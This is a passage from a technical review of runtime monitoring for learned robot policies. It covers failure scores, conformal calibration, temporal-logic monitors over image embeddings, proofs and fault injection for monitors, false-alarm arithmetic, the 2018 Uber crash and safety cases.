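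An engineer could train a classifier to recognise a bad grasp, but that adds another neural network, with the limits on proof described earlier. Most researchers instead compute a failure score, which should stay low in successful runs and rise when something goes wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm shows only that the run looks unlike successful ones, so it is less informative than a violation of requirement A. Requirement A can be checked without a failure score, because joint angles mean the same thing whatever program moves the arm.

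### Unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks are often unreliable on inputs that differ from their training data, so a monitor can measure how unfamiliar the current input is. Seligmann and colleagues do this inside the policy. Just before its last layer, the VLA represents each planned action as a list of 1,024 numbers, called features. After training, the researchers pass the training data through the VLA once and record the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features. If f is the feature list during a run, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

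(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

For a single feature, this score is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. With more features, it also accounts for how they usually vary together. If two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the values 1 and 1 score about 1, while 1 and −1 score 20. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the training data almost never contains the second combination.

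The monitor calculates a distance for each action in the chunk and uses the largest. Both VLAs in the study start each plan from random noise, which would change the features even if the image stayed the same. Seligmann and colleagues therefore use the same noise for every measurement.

This method was adapted from one for image classifiers, so it could also suit the warehouse robot's person detector. An image of a worker crouching behind a pallet might get a high score, and the robot could slow down even though the detector reports nobody. But new paint on the floor could also make an image unfamiliar and raise the score without affecting the detector, and the detector can still miss a person in an image that looks ordinary.

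### Plans that keep changing

When a vision-language-action (VLA) model predicts a new chunk of actions, the robot has usually carried out only part of the previous one. The remaining actions cover the same time steps as the start of the new chunk, so a monitor can compare the two. Large differences suggest that the policy keeps changing its plan.

Sentinel, a 2024 system, used this idea. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel as a way to detect failures without examples of failure. Sentinel's consistency check, STAC, draws many possible chunks from the policy at each step and measures how much their distribution changes between steps. Drawing so many chunks is slow. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured 224 ms per check with 32 samples, compared with 67 ms for the policy alone.

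Newer methods compare only the chunks that the policy produces anyway. If m actions overlap and each contains D numbers, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, calculate

(1/mD) Σ ‖a_old − a_new‖²,

where the sum runs over the overlapping actions. A small network with about 24,000 parameters combines this error with the overall size of the commands and estimates the probability of failure.

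Seligmann and colleagues compare the planned gripper positions and divide the difference by the distance the new plan covers. A disagreement of 2 cm counts as 0.2 during a 10 cm movement and 1 during a 2 cm movement, when precision matters more. A policy may have a good reason to change its plan once, so each new score is 90% of the old score plus 10% of the latest disagreement. This smoothing delays the alarm. If the disagreement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the score passes 0.5 only at the seventh comparison.

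Neither the feature distance nor the comparison of plans works well when a policy confidently does the wrong thing. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that stops or ignores its instruction.

### Reading progress from the network

The features before the last layer are an example of activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes to produce its output. A probe is a small model that estimates some other quantity from them. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to estimate how much of the task remains.

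They label each moment t of a successful demonstration of length T with the fraction of time remaining, 1 − t/T. Linear regression then finds weights w and a constant b that predict this fraction from the activations z. During a run, the failure score is

(wᵀz + b) − (1 − t/T̄),

where T̄ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose successful picks take 20 s on average. After 12 s, 40% of the task should remain. If the probe estimates 70%, the robot is behind schedule and its score is 0.3.

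Training the probe requires no failed runs or human labels, and the probe uses activations the policy has already computed. Its scores separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 0.5. However, the probe relies on the same network that may be making the mistake. If the policy mistakes an empty gripper for a full one, its activations may indicate normal progress.

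Failed runs can make a detector more accurate, but they are hard to label because a robot that drops a carrot at the last moment may have done everything right until then. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train a detector with labels that record only whether each run succeeded. Training pushes the detector's highest score in a failed run above its highest score in a successful run by a fixed margin. Within each failed run, the method also finds the sharpest rise in the score and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. The detector thus learns roughly when failures begin, even though no one labels when they start.

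Liu and colleagues use a simpler label that rises steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end. Their detector works on camera images instead of the policy's activations. A second network predicts the image features after the movement from the current features and the planned chunk, and the same detector evaluates the prediction. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm before the arm moves.

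### A vision-language model as judge

Sentinel's other component uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model receives images of the run and a question about whether the robot is making progress. It can in principle detect that the robot has picked up the wrong cup, even if the robot's movements are smooth and the scene is familiar.

The drawback is that these models are slow. In simulation, Park and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL to judge each step from the images so far. It took 2.343 s per step, while their own detector took 0.001 s and was more accurate. At top speed, the warehouse robot drives 3.5 m in that time. A larger model might judge better, but it would probably need more time or a network connection. This kind of monitor is better suited to deciding whether to abandon a pick than to preventing a collision.

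Models that only estimate progress are faster. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one called RoboMeter, which took 109 ms per estimate, while their image detector took 9.72 ms. RoboMeter was nearly as accurate in simulation, but it sometimes gave high progress estimates for runs that failed.

### Setting the threshold

All these methods produce a number, and someone has to choose the value that triggers an alarm. Conformal calibration uses successful runs to set this threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. Suppose the warehouse engineers record 99 successful picks and accept false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

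1. For each of the 99 runs, they record the highest score that the monitor reached.
2. They sort these 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They calculate k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the target rate, n is the number of runs and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here k = 0.95 × 100 = 95.
4. They set the threshold at the 95th smallest score. The monitor raises an alarm if a new run exceeds it at any moment.

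The method assumes that a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. The new run's highest score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. On a day with 200 successful picks, the engineers should expect up to ten false alarms.

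Stricter targets require more calibration runs. A 5% target requires at least 19, because with fewer, the score the formula selects doesn't exist. A target of one false alarm in 200 successful picks requires at least 199.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have recorded. If the runs are independent, about one in twenty sets of 99 runs gives a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 9%, or 18 false alarms a day. With only 20 calibration runs, about one set in twenty gives a rate above 14%, or 28 a day. Because the engineers keep the same threshold every day, a high rate won't average out to 5% over time.

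The guarantee holds only if new successful runs resemble the 99 calibration runs. This condition fails if the warehouse switches to glossy tape that reflects light, the gripper pads wear down, or the engineers recorded all 99 runs on one sunny morning. The false-alarm rate could then rise to 40% or fall to almost zero, and the engineers can't tell from the guarantee which will happen. They can detect a rise by counting false alarms. If 200 successful picks produce 30 alarms instead of about ten, they should recalibrate. They should also recalibrate after every update to the policy, because an update can change the scores even if the warehouse stays the same.

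Limiting false alarms doesn't limit missed failures, since the calibration uses no failed runs. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 5% of runs, regardless of what the robot did, would meet the false-alarm target but miss 95% of failures. Calibrating for missed failures requires failed runs that resemble future failures. These are harder to collect because failures may be rare, damaging or different each time.

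Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 200 picks succeed and ten fail each day. If the monitor detects eight of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes, it raises 18 alarms, of which ten are false.

### Five tasks on a real robot arm

Seligmann and colleagues tested their feature distance and plan comparison together on a real robot arm, raising an alarm if either passed its threshold. They fine-tuned two VLAs, X-VLA with 0.9 billion parameters and π0.5 with 3.6 billion, on 100 demonstrations per task. The tests included familiar arrangements and altered ones, with objects in new places, different colours or extra items, but every task remained possible.

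The researchers calibrated on 20 successful runs from each combination of task and policy, with a 5% target. The run counts below include these 20, but the rates don't. The table omits a sixth task, stacking cups, because the published rates are identical for both policies, which suggests a copying error.

| Task | X-VLA runs | Failures detected | False alarms | π0.5 runs | Failures detected | False alarms |
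|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two small blocks | 84 | 52% | 0% | 75 | 82% | 14% |
| Put red cubes in a drawer | 87 | 96% | 7% | 121 | 69% | 33% |
| Move a carrot in a toy kitchen | 62 | 100% | 14% | 72 | 89% | 12% |
| Stack two T-shaped objects | 104 | 89% | 0% | 101 | 66% | 0% |
| Put the named cup in a mixer | 81 | 92% | 17% | 80 | 33% | 0% |

False alarms exceeded 5% in six of the ten combinations, partly because the monitor has two thresholds. If each allows 5%, together they can produce up to 10%. On the drawer task with π0.5, the plan comparison alone raised false alarms in 25% of successful runs and the feature distance in 12%.

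Some of the rates also come from very few runs. X-VLA stacked the T-shaped objects successfully in about 22 of 104 runs. Calibration used 20 of the successful runs, so the 0% false-alarm rate comes from the remaining two or so.

STAC's weakest detection rate was 33%, on the mixer task, even though its false-alarm rate there was 0%. A monitor can therefore avoid false alarms and still miss most failures. A competing method that samples 32 chunks and measures their spread detected 77% of the same failures, with false alarms in 1% of successful runs. It was too slow to run live, so the researchers applied it to recordings. With X-VLA, STAC missed every failure on all five tasks.

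Seligmann and colleagues report a combined measure of precision and delay rather than warning times in seconds. On this measure, the feature distance usually gave earlier warnings than other methods with similar accuracy. The complete monitor added only 1 to 3 ms to each planning step.

### Seven monitors on the same recordings

Liu and colleagues tested their monitor on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, with a separately fine-tuned π0.5 for each task. They trained the monitor on 40 to 200 successful and failed runs, depending on the task, and evaluated it on 40 others. The monitor recorded alarms but didn't intervene, so they could apply six other monitors to the same runs afterwards.

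They report balanced accuracy, the average of two percentages: failures that triggered an alarm and successful runs that didn't. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Liu and colleagues' monitor | Best of the other six | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold cloth | 71% | 69% | 61% |
| Stack plates | 90% | 89% | 72% |
| Pick cubes | 80% | 80% | 55% |

A different monitor came closest on each task, so an engineer who chose one of the six in advance would probably have done worse than the middle column. The top scores differ little. The policy succeeded in 75% of the 40 plate-stacking runs, so about ten failed, and one more missed failure would lower the balanced accuracy by five percentage points.

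Balanced accuracy also doesn't show the tradeoff between missed failures and false alarms, which matters to an operator. A score of 80% could mean that the monitor detected every failure but raised false alarms in 40% of successful runs, or that it detected 60% of failures and raised no false alarms.

The study doesn't report warning times in seconds for the real robot, but its scores allow an estimate. Time-weighted accuracy gives less credit for later alarms, so an alarm 30% of the way through a failed run earns 70% credit. For the cubes, this score was 71.8%, and balanced accuracy was 80.0%. The difference implies that the average alarm in a detected failure came between 16% and 27% of the way through the run. For the plates, it came between 16% and 21%. Alarms this early leave plenty of time to respond, though some may reflect a difficult starting position rather than anything the robot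 did.

### New tasks and incompatible measures

A detector that learns from failures may work less well on tasks that were not in its training data. Park and colleagues tested this on an xArm 6 robot arm with π0.5. On familiar cube tasks, an earlier detector called SAFE-MLP reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, and their own detector reached 97%. On new cube tasks, SAFE-MLP fell to 80% and their detector to 91%. On new kitchen tasks, SAFE-MLP reached 88% and their detector 97%.

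These results are not comparable with the apparently weaker results of Liu and colleagues, because the two studies used different robots and tasks. Park and colleagues also averaged their results over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%. With a looser target, a monitor detects more failures, which can raise balanced accuracy even though false alarms become more common. Bhardwaj and colleagues reported AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. In their ActProbe study, Huang and colleagues measured how well scores separate failures from successes after the first quarter of a run.

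The same monitor can perform very differently on different tasks. LogpZO, which measures how unfamiliar an input is, had a balanced accuracy of 90% on Park and colleagues' familiar kitchen tasks but 63% on Liu and colleagues' cube tasks. Speeds are also hard to compare because the teams used different graphics processors, and only some of their figures include the policy's computing time.

The way a test ends can also make failures too easy to detect. If the robot stops as soon as it succeeds, the longest runs are all failures, and a monitor can identify them from elapsed time alone. Seligmann and colleagues therefore continued every run to the time limit, even after a success.

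### Temporal formulas over images

A failure score doesn't show which requirement the robot has broken. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, bring formulas back by defining predicates with example images. A pretrained network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and usually gives similar scenes similar embeddings. The engineer supplies reference images of a concept, such as a gripper holding a box. The predicate is true if the current embedding z is close enough to at least one reference embedding g:

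min ‖z − g‖ ≤ ε.

Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) combines these predicates with the operators of LTL, so an engineer can write "if the gripper is holding a box, it keeps holding it until the box is over the packing station" without training a separate classifier for each predicate.

In one of the paper's examples, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the formula requires the object to stay ungrasped. In four successive images, the distance to the nearest reference image is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold is 0.409, so the first three images satisfy the predicate. The fourth violates it because the gripper has closed on the object. As in STL, the difference from the threshold gives a margin. The third image passes by 0.006, but this number has no physical unit, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the gripper was a millimetre or a centimetre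 from the object.

One way to choose the threshold is to find the value that best matches labelled images, as measured by F1. This score combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found). The other way is conformal calibration, which here limits missed cases instead of false alarms. For each calibration run, Kapoor and colleagues take the greatest distance among the images that truly show the concept, then choose the threshold from the sorted distances with the same formula for k. In a simulated driving task, conformal calibration raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

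A threshold that makes a predicate easy to satisfy is cautious only if the predicate describes a danger. For "a hand is near the gripper", such a threshold causes unnecessary alarms but misses fewer hands. For "the gripper is holding the box", the monitor may report a secure grip after the box has slipped.

Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two measures of unfamiliarity on three simulated manipulation tasks. The table shows F1 scores.

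| Task | ETL | LogpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push blocks into boxes of matching colours | 0.593 | below 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Arrange coloured blocks in a target area | 0.897 | at most 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Pick up an object and place it beyond a wall | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

ETL had the best average, but no method did well at sorting blocks by colour. The team suggests that changes to the scene had ambiguous effects on the embeddings in that task.

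They also tested ETL on recordings of real robots from DROID, a public dataset. Over five recordings, ETL identified the phases of each task with an average F1 of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. It found the correct order of phases in four of the five. In the other, the phases were too similar for the encoder to distinguish. The sample is small and the recordings are demonstrations, so this test shows that ETL can follow a task but doesn't measure how well it detects a learned policy's failures.

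An ETL monitor also evaluates each formula as if the run had just ended, so it reports "the box eventually reaches the packing station" as violated until the box arrives. This verdict can still change, like the "current" verdicts described earlier, so it should not trigger an alarm.

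## Testing and proving the monitor itself

A monitor is software too, and it can be wrong. The error may be in the requirement, the formula that expresses it, the code that evaluates the formula, or the data that reaches the code. Each needs its own check, because correct code can still evaluate the wrong formula.

| Source of error | Example on the warehouse robot | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
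| Requirement | No rule forbids the arm to unfold during a drive | Review of example traces |
| Formula | "At some moment in the next 1.5 s" lets the robot speed up again beside the person | Simulation |
| Code | A timer keeps running after one person leaves, so the next person sets off a false alarm | Generated code, or a proof |
| Data | A joint sensor sticks at zero while the arm is out | Deliberate fault injection |

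### Reviewing example traces

People who know the warehouse but not temporal logic can still review a requirement. The engineer shows them short traces, and they say what the monitor should report before they see its verdicts.

| Trace | What the reviewers want | Verdict on requirement A |
|---|---|---|
| The arm folds, then a node requests a drive | No alarm | No violation |
| A node requests a drive with the arm half folded | Alarm | Violation |
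| The arm unfolds in the middle of a drive | Alarm | No violation |
| A node requests a drive before the first joint reading | Alarm | Depends on the monitor's starting state |

The formula expresses requirement A correctly, so the disagreement about the arm that unfolds mid-drive means the engineer has to add a requirement. The request before the first joint reading shows whether the monitor starts in the cautious state. Traces close to a threshold are also useful, since one with a joint at 0.06 radians would reveal that somebody had typed 0.5 instead of 0.05. The engineer can also test the set of traces by deliberately breaking the formula, for instance by deleting the □. If no verdict changes, the set needs another trace.

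A monitor that lacks a requirement can miss a whole class of faults. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* reports 108 simulated drives per monitor, with faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and 44% of the missions succeeded, the same as with no monitor. Another monitor checked the mission rules only against the current state. It detected 41% of the faults, but mission success stayed at 44% because it often intervened too late. Applying the rules to predicted states raised detection to 59% and success to 73%.

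### Simulating runs whose outcome is known

A formula can misstate a sound requirement. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, monitor robot arms in simulated kitchens and on simulated tabletops. One of their rules is that a grasp must stay stable until the robot releases the object:

□(grasped → (stable U released)).

"Until" requires the robot to release the bottle eventually, so a recording that ends while the robot is still holding it firmly doesn't satisfy the formula, even though nothing went wrong. Testing the monitor on a few harmless simulated runs would reveal this problem.

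Simulated crashes test the opposite error, a formula that gives no alarm or gives it too late. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a neural-network controller and a separate monitor that used a laser scanner and could trigger emergency braking. They tested the monitor in three steps:

1. Let the controller drive without the monitor until it crashes or arrives, and record its actions.
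2. Replay those actions with the monitor running but unable to brake. Count any alert more than 2 s before the crash as false.
3. In the last 2 s, let the monitor brake, and see whether the car still crashes.

If the monitor could brake throughout the replay, an early false alarm might slow the car so that it never met the hazard that causes the crash being tested. The replay measures coverage and the false-alarm rate. Coverage is the number of crashes the monitor prevents divided by the number that would happen without it. The false-alarm rate is the share of checks in safe states that raise an alert.

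The method leaves out crashes that the monitor causes by braking unnecessarily. Coverage also depends on the controller. A retrained controller may crash less often but in situations that the monitor handles badly, so the engineer has to repeat the test after every update.

### Proving generated code

Generating the monitor from the formula removes most opportunities for programming mistakes, but the generator may have bugs of its own. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves the correctness of the C code generated from Copilot, a language in the NASA toolchain discussed earlier. The proof uses a bisimulation, which matches the states of two programs. If the programs start in matching states, and the same input always takes them from matching states to matching states with the same output, then they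 will always produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

Engineers used CopilotVerifier for monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors warned before a dangerous mode change, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. CopilotVerifier's proof was only part of the case for flying the monitors. The team also used randomised tests, which are weaker evidence than a proof, to show that the monitors would not crash and that they used limited time and memory.

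### LeanSafeHRC

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor, written in Lean 4, for robots that work beside people. Lean 4 is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The theorems describe the same functions that run, which avoids a separate step from specification to code.

The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed and the contact force, along with the robot's operating mode, whether a person is present and whether there is an emergency signal. An engineer supplies a warning distance, a shorter stopping distance, and limits on speed and force. The monitor then works as follows:

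1. It derives a base risk from the distance: safe, warning or danger.
2. It raises the risk if necessary. Excessive speed makes it at least "warning", excessive force makes it at least "danger", and an emergency signal makes it "emergency". This step can never lower the risk.
3. It looks up which actions the safety policy permits at that risk.
4. It chooses the least restrictive of them.

| Risk | Permitted actions | Chosen action |
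|---|---|---|
| Safe | All four | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed, protective stop, emergency stop | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved three main theorems in Lean: the policy always permits the chosen action, the robot continues unrestricted only if the risk is "safe", and no permitted action is less severe than the chosen one. The third theorem matters because a monitor that ordered an emergency stop every time would satisfy the first two.

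He also ran the monitor on seven invented situations, and it produced the expected output in each. For example, when a person was at a safe distance but the contact force was too high, it returned a protective stop.

The three theorems hold for any choice of thresholds, even unsafe ones. If somebody enters a stopping distance of 2 cm instead of 2 m, the theorems still hold, but the robot could hit people. Rashid leaves it to the monitor's users to validate the thresholds. His proofs also start after the measurements have arrived, so they don't cover the sensors or the software that reads them. He has not yet connected the monitor to live sensors or a physical robot.

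The monitor also can't express timing requirements, such as the 1.5 s in requirement B, because it evaluates each set of measurements separately. If the robot doesn't slow down when ordered to, the monitor will repeat the order but can't respond to the delay itself.

### Why a small monitor is easier to prove

Luckcuck and colleagues note that a monitor is often easier to verify than the system it watches because it is simpler. In LeanSafeHRC, three distance bands and two possible values each for speed, force, human presence and the emergency signal make 48 cases, or 240 if the robot's five operating modes count separately. The mission program of Ingrand's drone produced more than 1.5 billion classes, whereas the monitor for requirement A has three states and three kinds of event, so a person can quickly check all nine transitions.

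A monitor can be this small because it relies on so many assumptions. Rashid's monitor compares a distance with a threshold, whereas a proof about the robot's controller has to account for the motion that produces that distance. The monitor also doesn't need to plan a route or find a good grasp. If engineers retrain the controller but don't change the monitor, the proof of the monitor's code remains valid, though the monitor's coverage may have changed.

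### Injecting faults into a surgical robot

Testing a monitor by waiting for real hazards takes too long. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of hazards, an engineer must see it catch 299 independent hazards without missing any. If a hazard occurs every ten shifts, that takes 2,990 shifts, or about eight years at one shift a day. In fault injection, the engineer causes faults deliberately instead of waiting for them.

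Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, did this on a physical robot, the RAVEN II, an open-source research platform for remote surgery that runs on ROS. Its software checks each motor command for excessive current and sends a regular signal to a separate safety processor. If the check finds a dangerous command, the software stops sending the signal, and the safety processor puts the robot into an emergency stop. The signal would also stop if the software crashed.

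The researchers first analysed how the robot could harm a patient and used the causes they found to choose where to inject faults. They simulated 45 scenarios by changing values at 25 places in 13 software functions while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement. Most of the 2,146 injections either had no visible effect or crashed the system before it could fully log the effect. The researchers therefore repeated selected scenarios with 368 more injections and recorded the results by hand.

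In 23 scenarios, the fault corrupted the surgeon's commands or the control calculations. The published breakdown accounts for 22 of them:

| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The current check triggered an emergency stop | 9 |
| Unintended movement, a collision or broken cables | 6 |
| The robot hung without potential harm | 4 |
| No effect | 3 |

The check caught 9 of the 15 harmful outcomes. Nobody knows how common each fault is in an operating theatre, so this result can't be used to estimate how often the check would work there.

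Nothing monitored the robot's start-up procedure or the USB link to its motors. When the researchers intermittently set the estimated motor speed to zero during start-up, an instrument overshot its position and hit the floor of the surgical field. Faults they injected into the USB link made the arms jump and broke their cables, and there was no hardware check to stop the commands. The robot's original specification called for feedback from the motors and brakes to the safety processor, but the actual robot lacked it.

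Injecting faults can also disturb the robot in unintended ways. At first the team paused the running software with a debugger to change its data. The control program has to finish each cycle within a millisecond, and the pauses alone made the instruments vibrate. For that program, the team compiled the faults into the code instead.

### Choosing which faults to inject

The result of testing a monitor depends heavily on which faults the test includes. *AgriSense* (2026) describes a robot in a virtual greenhouse whose software checks the inputs to a neural network before using them. The check rejected all 52 inputs that were missing, out of date or out of step with each other. A test with only those three kinds of fault would have given it a perfect score, but it also accepted all 64 inputs with extreme or non-finite values, and one with a timestamp in the future.

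The warehouse robot's list should include non-finite values. Software often represents a failed calculation as "not a number", and in most programming languages the comparison d ≤ 2 is false when d has this value. The monitor for requirement B would then treat a person at an unknown distance as far away. The list should also include frozen joint angles, lost messages, and readings that arrive after the driving request they should precede.

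A monitor's detection rate also depends on the size of the faults used to test it. *Operating-Condition Residual Normalization* presents a monitor for the motion sensors of automated vehicles that detected 76.35% of the samples with injected faults. It detected 93.99% of the samples whose faults were above a stated minimum size. These made up 80.1% of the faulty samples, so the monitor caught only about 5% of those with smaller faults. Reporting only the 76.35% or only the 93.99% would be misleading.

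Injecting one fault can show that a monitor works, but not how often it does. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, researchers reduced a gripper's force to 40 N so that its target slipped away. Monitors for two requirements reported the fault about 134 s after the grasp began, just as the gripper lost the target. The alarm would have been useful for diagnosis but too late to prevent the loss.

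### Twenty-nine false alarms a shift

Suppose a monitor on the warehouse robot checks for danger ten times a second. In an eight-hour shift, it makes

10 × 3,600 × 8 = 288,000 checks.

If it wrongly reports danger in one check out of 10,000, it raises about 29 false alarms per shift. Now suppose a real hazard occurs once in ten shifts and the monitor catches it 99% of the time. That adds 0.099 real alarms per shift, so the share of alarms that are real is

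0.099 / (28.8 + 0.099) ≈ 0.3%.

A supervisor would deal with about 290 false alarms for each real one. This rate applies to each check, unlike the conformal thresholds described earlier, which limit false alarms per run.

A monitor with good published accuracy figures can still raise mostly false alarms when faults are rare. The motion-sensor monitor had a precision of 97.34%, the share of its alarms that were correct, and raised false alarms on 0.76% of fault-free samples. These figures imply that about 27% of the test samples contained a fault. If only one sample in 10,000 did, about 1% of the monitor's alarms would be correct. At ten checks a second, it would raise roughly 2,200 false alarms per eight-hour shift.

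A low false-alarm rate also takes many checks to establish. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 checks, the engineer needs about 30,000 independent checks without a false alarm. The robot makes that many in 50 minutes, but consecutive checks are far from independent. Fifty minutes in an empty aisle can't establish how often the monitor would raise false alarms at the loading dock at sunset.

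### Waiting for confirmation

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm only after several violations in a row. How well this works depends on whether false violations occur singly or in clusters. The table gives false alarms per shift for both cases. In the clustered case, a false violation has a 50% chance of recurring at the next check.

| Violations required | If errors are independent | If half of them recur | Added delay | Extra distance at 1.5 m/s |
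|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 | 0 s | 0 cm |
| 2 | 0.003 | 14 | 0.1 s | 15 cm |
| 3 | below 0.000001 | 7 | 0.2 s | 30 cm |
| 6 | practically none | 0.9 | 0.5 s | 75 cm |

If errors are independent, requiring one confirmation reduces false alarms from 29 per shift to one in about 350 shifts. But a reflection from a wet floor can easily last half a second, so the figures for clustered errors are more realistic for a camera. The engineer should measure how long false violations last before choosing how many confirmations to require.

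Confirmation can also suppress real alarms. If the monitor requires two consecutive violations and the detector finds a person only in every second frame, the monitor never raises an alarm. Requiring three violations in the last five checks would catch this case, but with a longer delay.

Requirement B leaves the monitor 47 ms to correct a missing slow-down command. At ten checks a second, waiting for one confirmation would take 100 ms, which is too long. At 30 checks a second, it takes 33 ms and leaves 14 ms. For requirement A, three joint readings at 100 a second span 20 ms, an acceptable delay for a parked robot.

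Where waiting is dangerous, the robot can start to slow down at the first violation and stop only if the next checks confirm it.

### Uber's one-second delay

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber told the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that it had introduced this "action suppression" because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

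| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts that she is in the car's path, and suppression begins |
| 0.2 s | Suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

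The car travelled almost 19 m during the suppressed second. A collision was probably unavoidable by the time that second began, but braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. The car could not brake that hard immediately, because Uber limited the build-up of braking to 5 m/s³, and reaching 7 m/s² at that rate takes 1.4 s.

Each time the pedestrian's classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The emergency rule therefore received correct information only 1.2 s before impact, although the sensors had been detecting her for more than four seconds by then.

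The software relied on the operator to act during the suppression but gave no alert when the suppression began. According to the NTSB, the operator had been looking down towards the centre console and looked up about a second before impact. Drivers typically need 2 to 3 s to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so an alert 1.2 s before impact would probably also have come too late.

When the second was over, the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. Its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce a collision's severity, so it planned a gentle slowdown. Uber later changed the software, which now brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid the impact.

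## Judging how much safety a monitor can assure

Before the warehouse robot goes into service, its manufacturer has to convince someone, such as the warehouse's safety manager or an outside assessor, that the robot is safe enough. Manufacturers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater pipe-inspection robot whose developers used this notation to break down its mission.

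If a safety case relies on a monitor, the argument is a chain:

1. The engineers have identified the hazards.
2. The monitored properties cover those hazards.
3. The sensors report truly.
4. The monitor reaches its verdict in time.
5. The response prevents the harm.

The assessor has to test every link, because the monitor can't do it alone. For requirement B, the results might be:

| Link | What could break it | Could the monitor detect this? |
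|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Nobody considered that a slow robot can still crush a person against a shelf | No |
| Properties | The formula lets the robot speed up again beside the person | No |
| Sensors | The detector misses someone in dark clothing | Only if another sensor disagrees |
| Timing | The monitor's own program freezes | No, but a separate device could |
| Response | Worn brakes slow the robot too little | Yes, but perhaps too late |

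The first two links depend entirely on people, because no event in a trace can show that the engineers wrote the wrong formula. The fourth needs a watchdog, a separate device that halts the robot when the monitor's regular signal stops. The safety processor of the RAVEN II surgical robot is one example. The fifth is the easiest to check in advance, since every routine stop at a shelf tests the brakes.

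Rough numbers show where extra work would help most. Suppose the properties cover 95% of the encounters that could injure somebody. Within those, the detector reports the person in 99% of cases. When it does, the monitor is on time in 99.9%, and when the monitor is on time, the brakes work in 99.99%. The whole chain then works in

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 ≈ 93.9%

of dangerous encounters. A monitor that was always on time would raise this only to 94.0%, while properties that covered 99% of the encounters would raise it to 97.9%. A proof of the monitor's code is therefore worth little if the engineers have neglected the hazard analysis.

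### Hazards without a property

Requirement B limits speed near people, which reduces the harm from a collision. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s cuts the robot's kinetic energy by a factor of 25. But a robot that meets requirement B can still crush someone if it traps them against a shelf and its motors keep pushing, because the injury then depends mainly on the pushing force.

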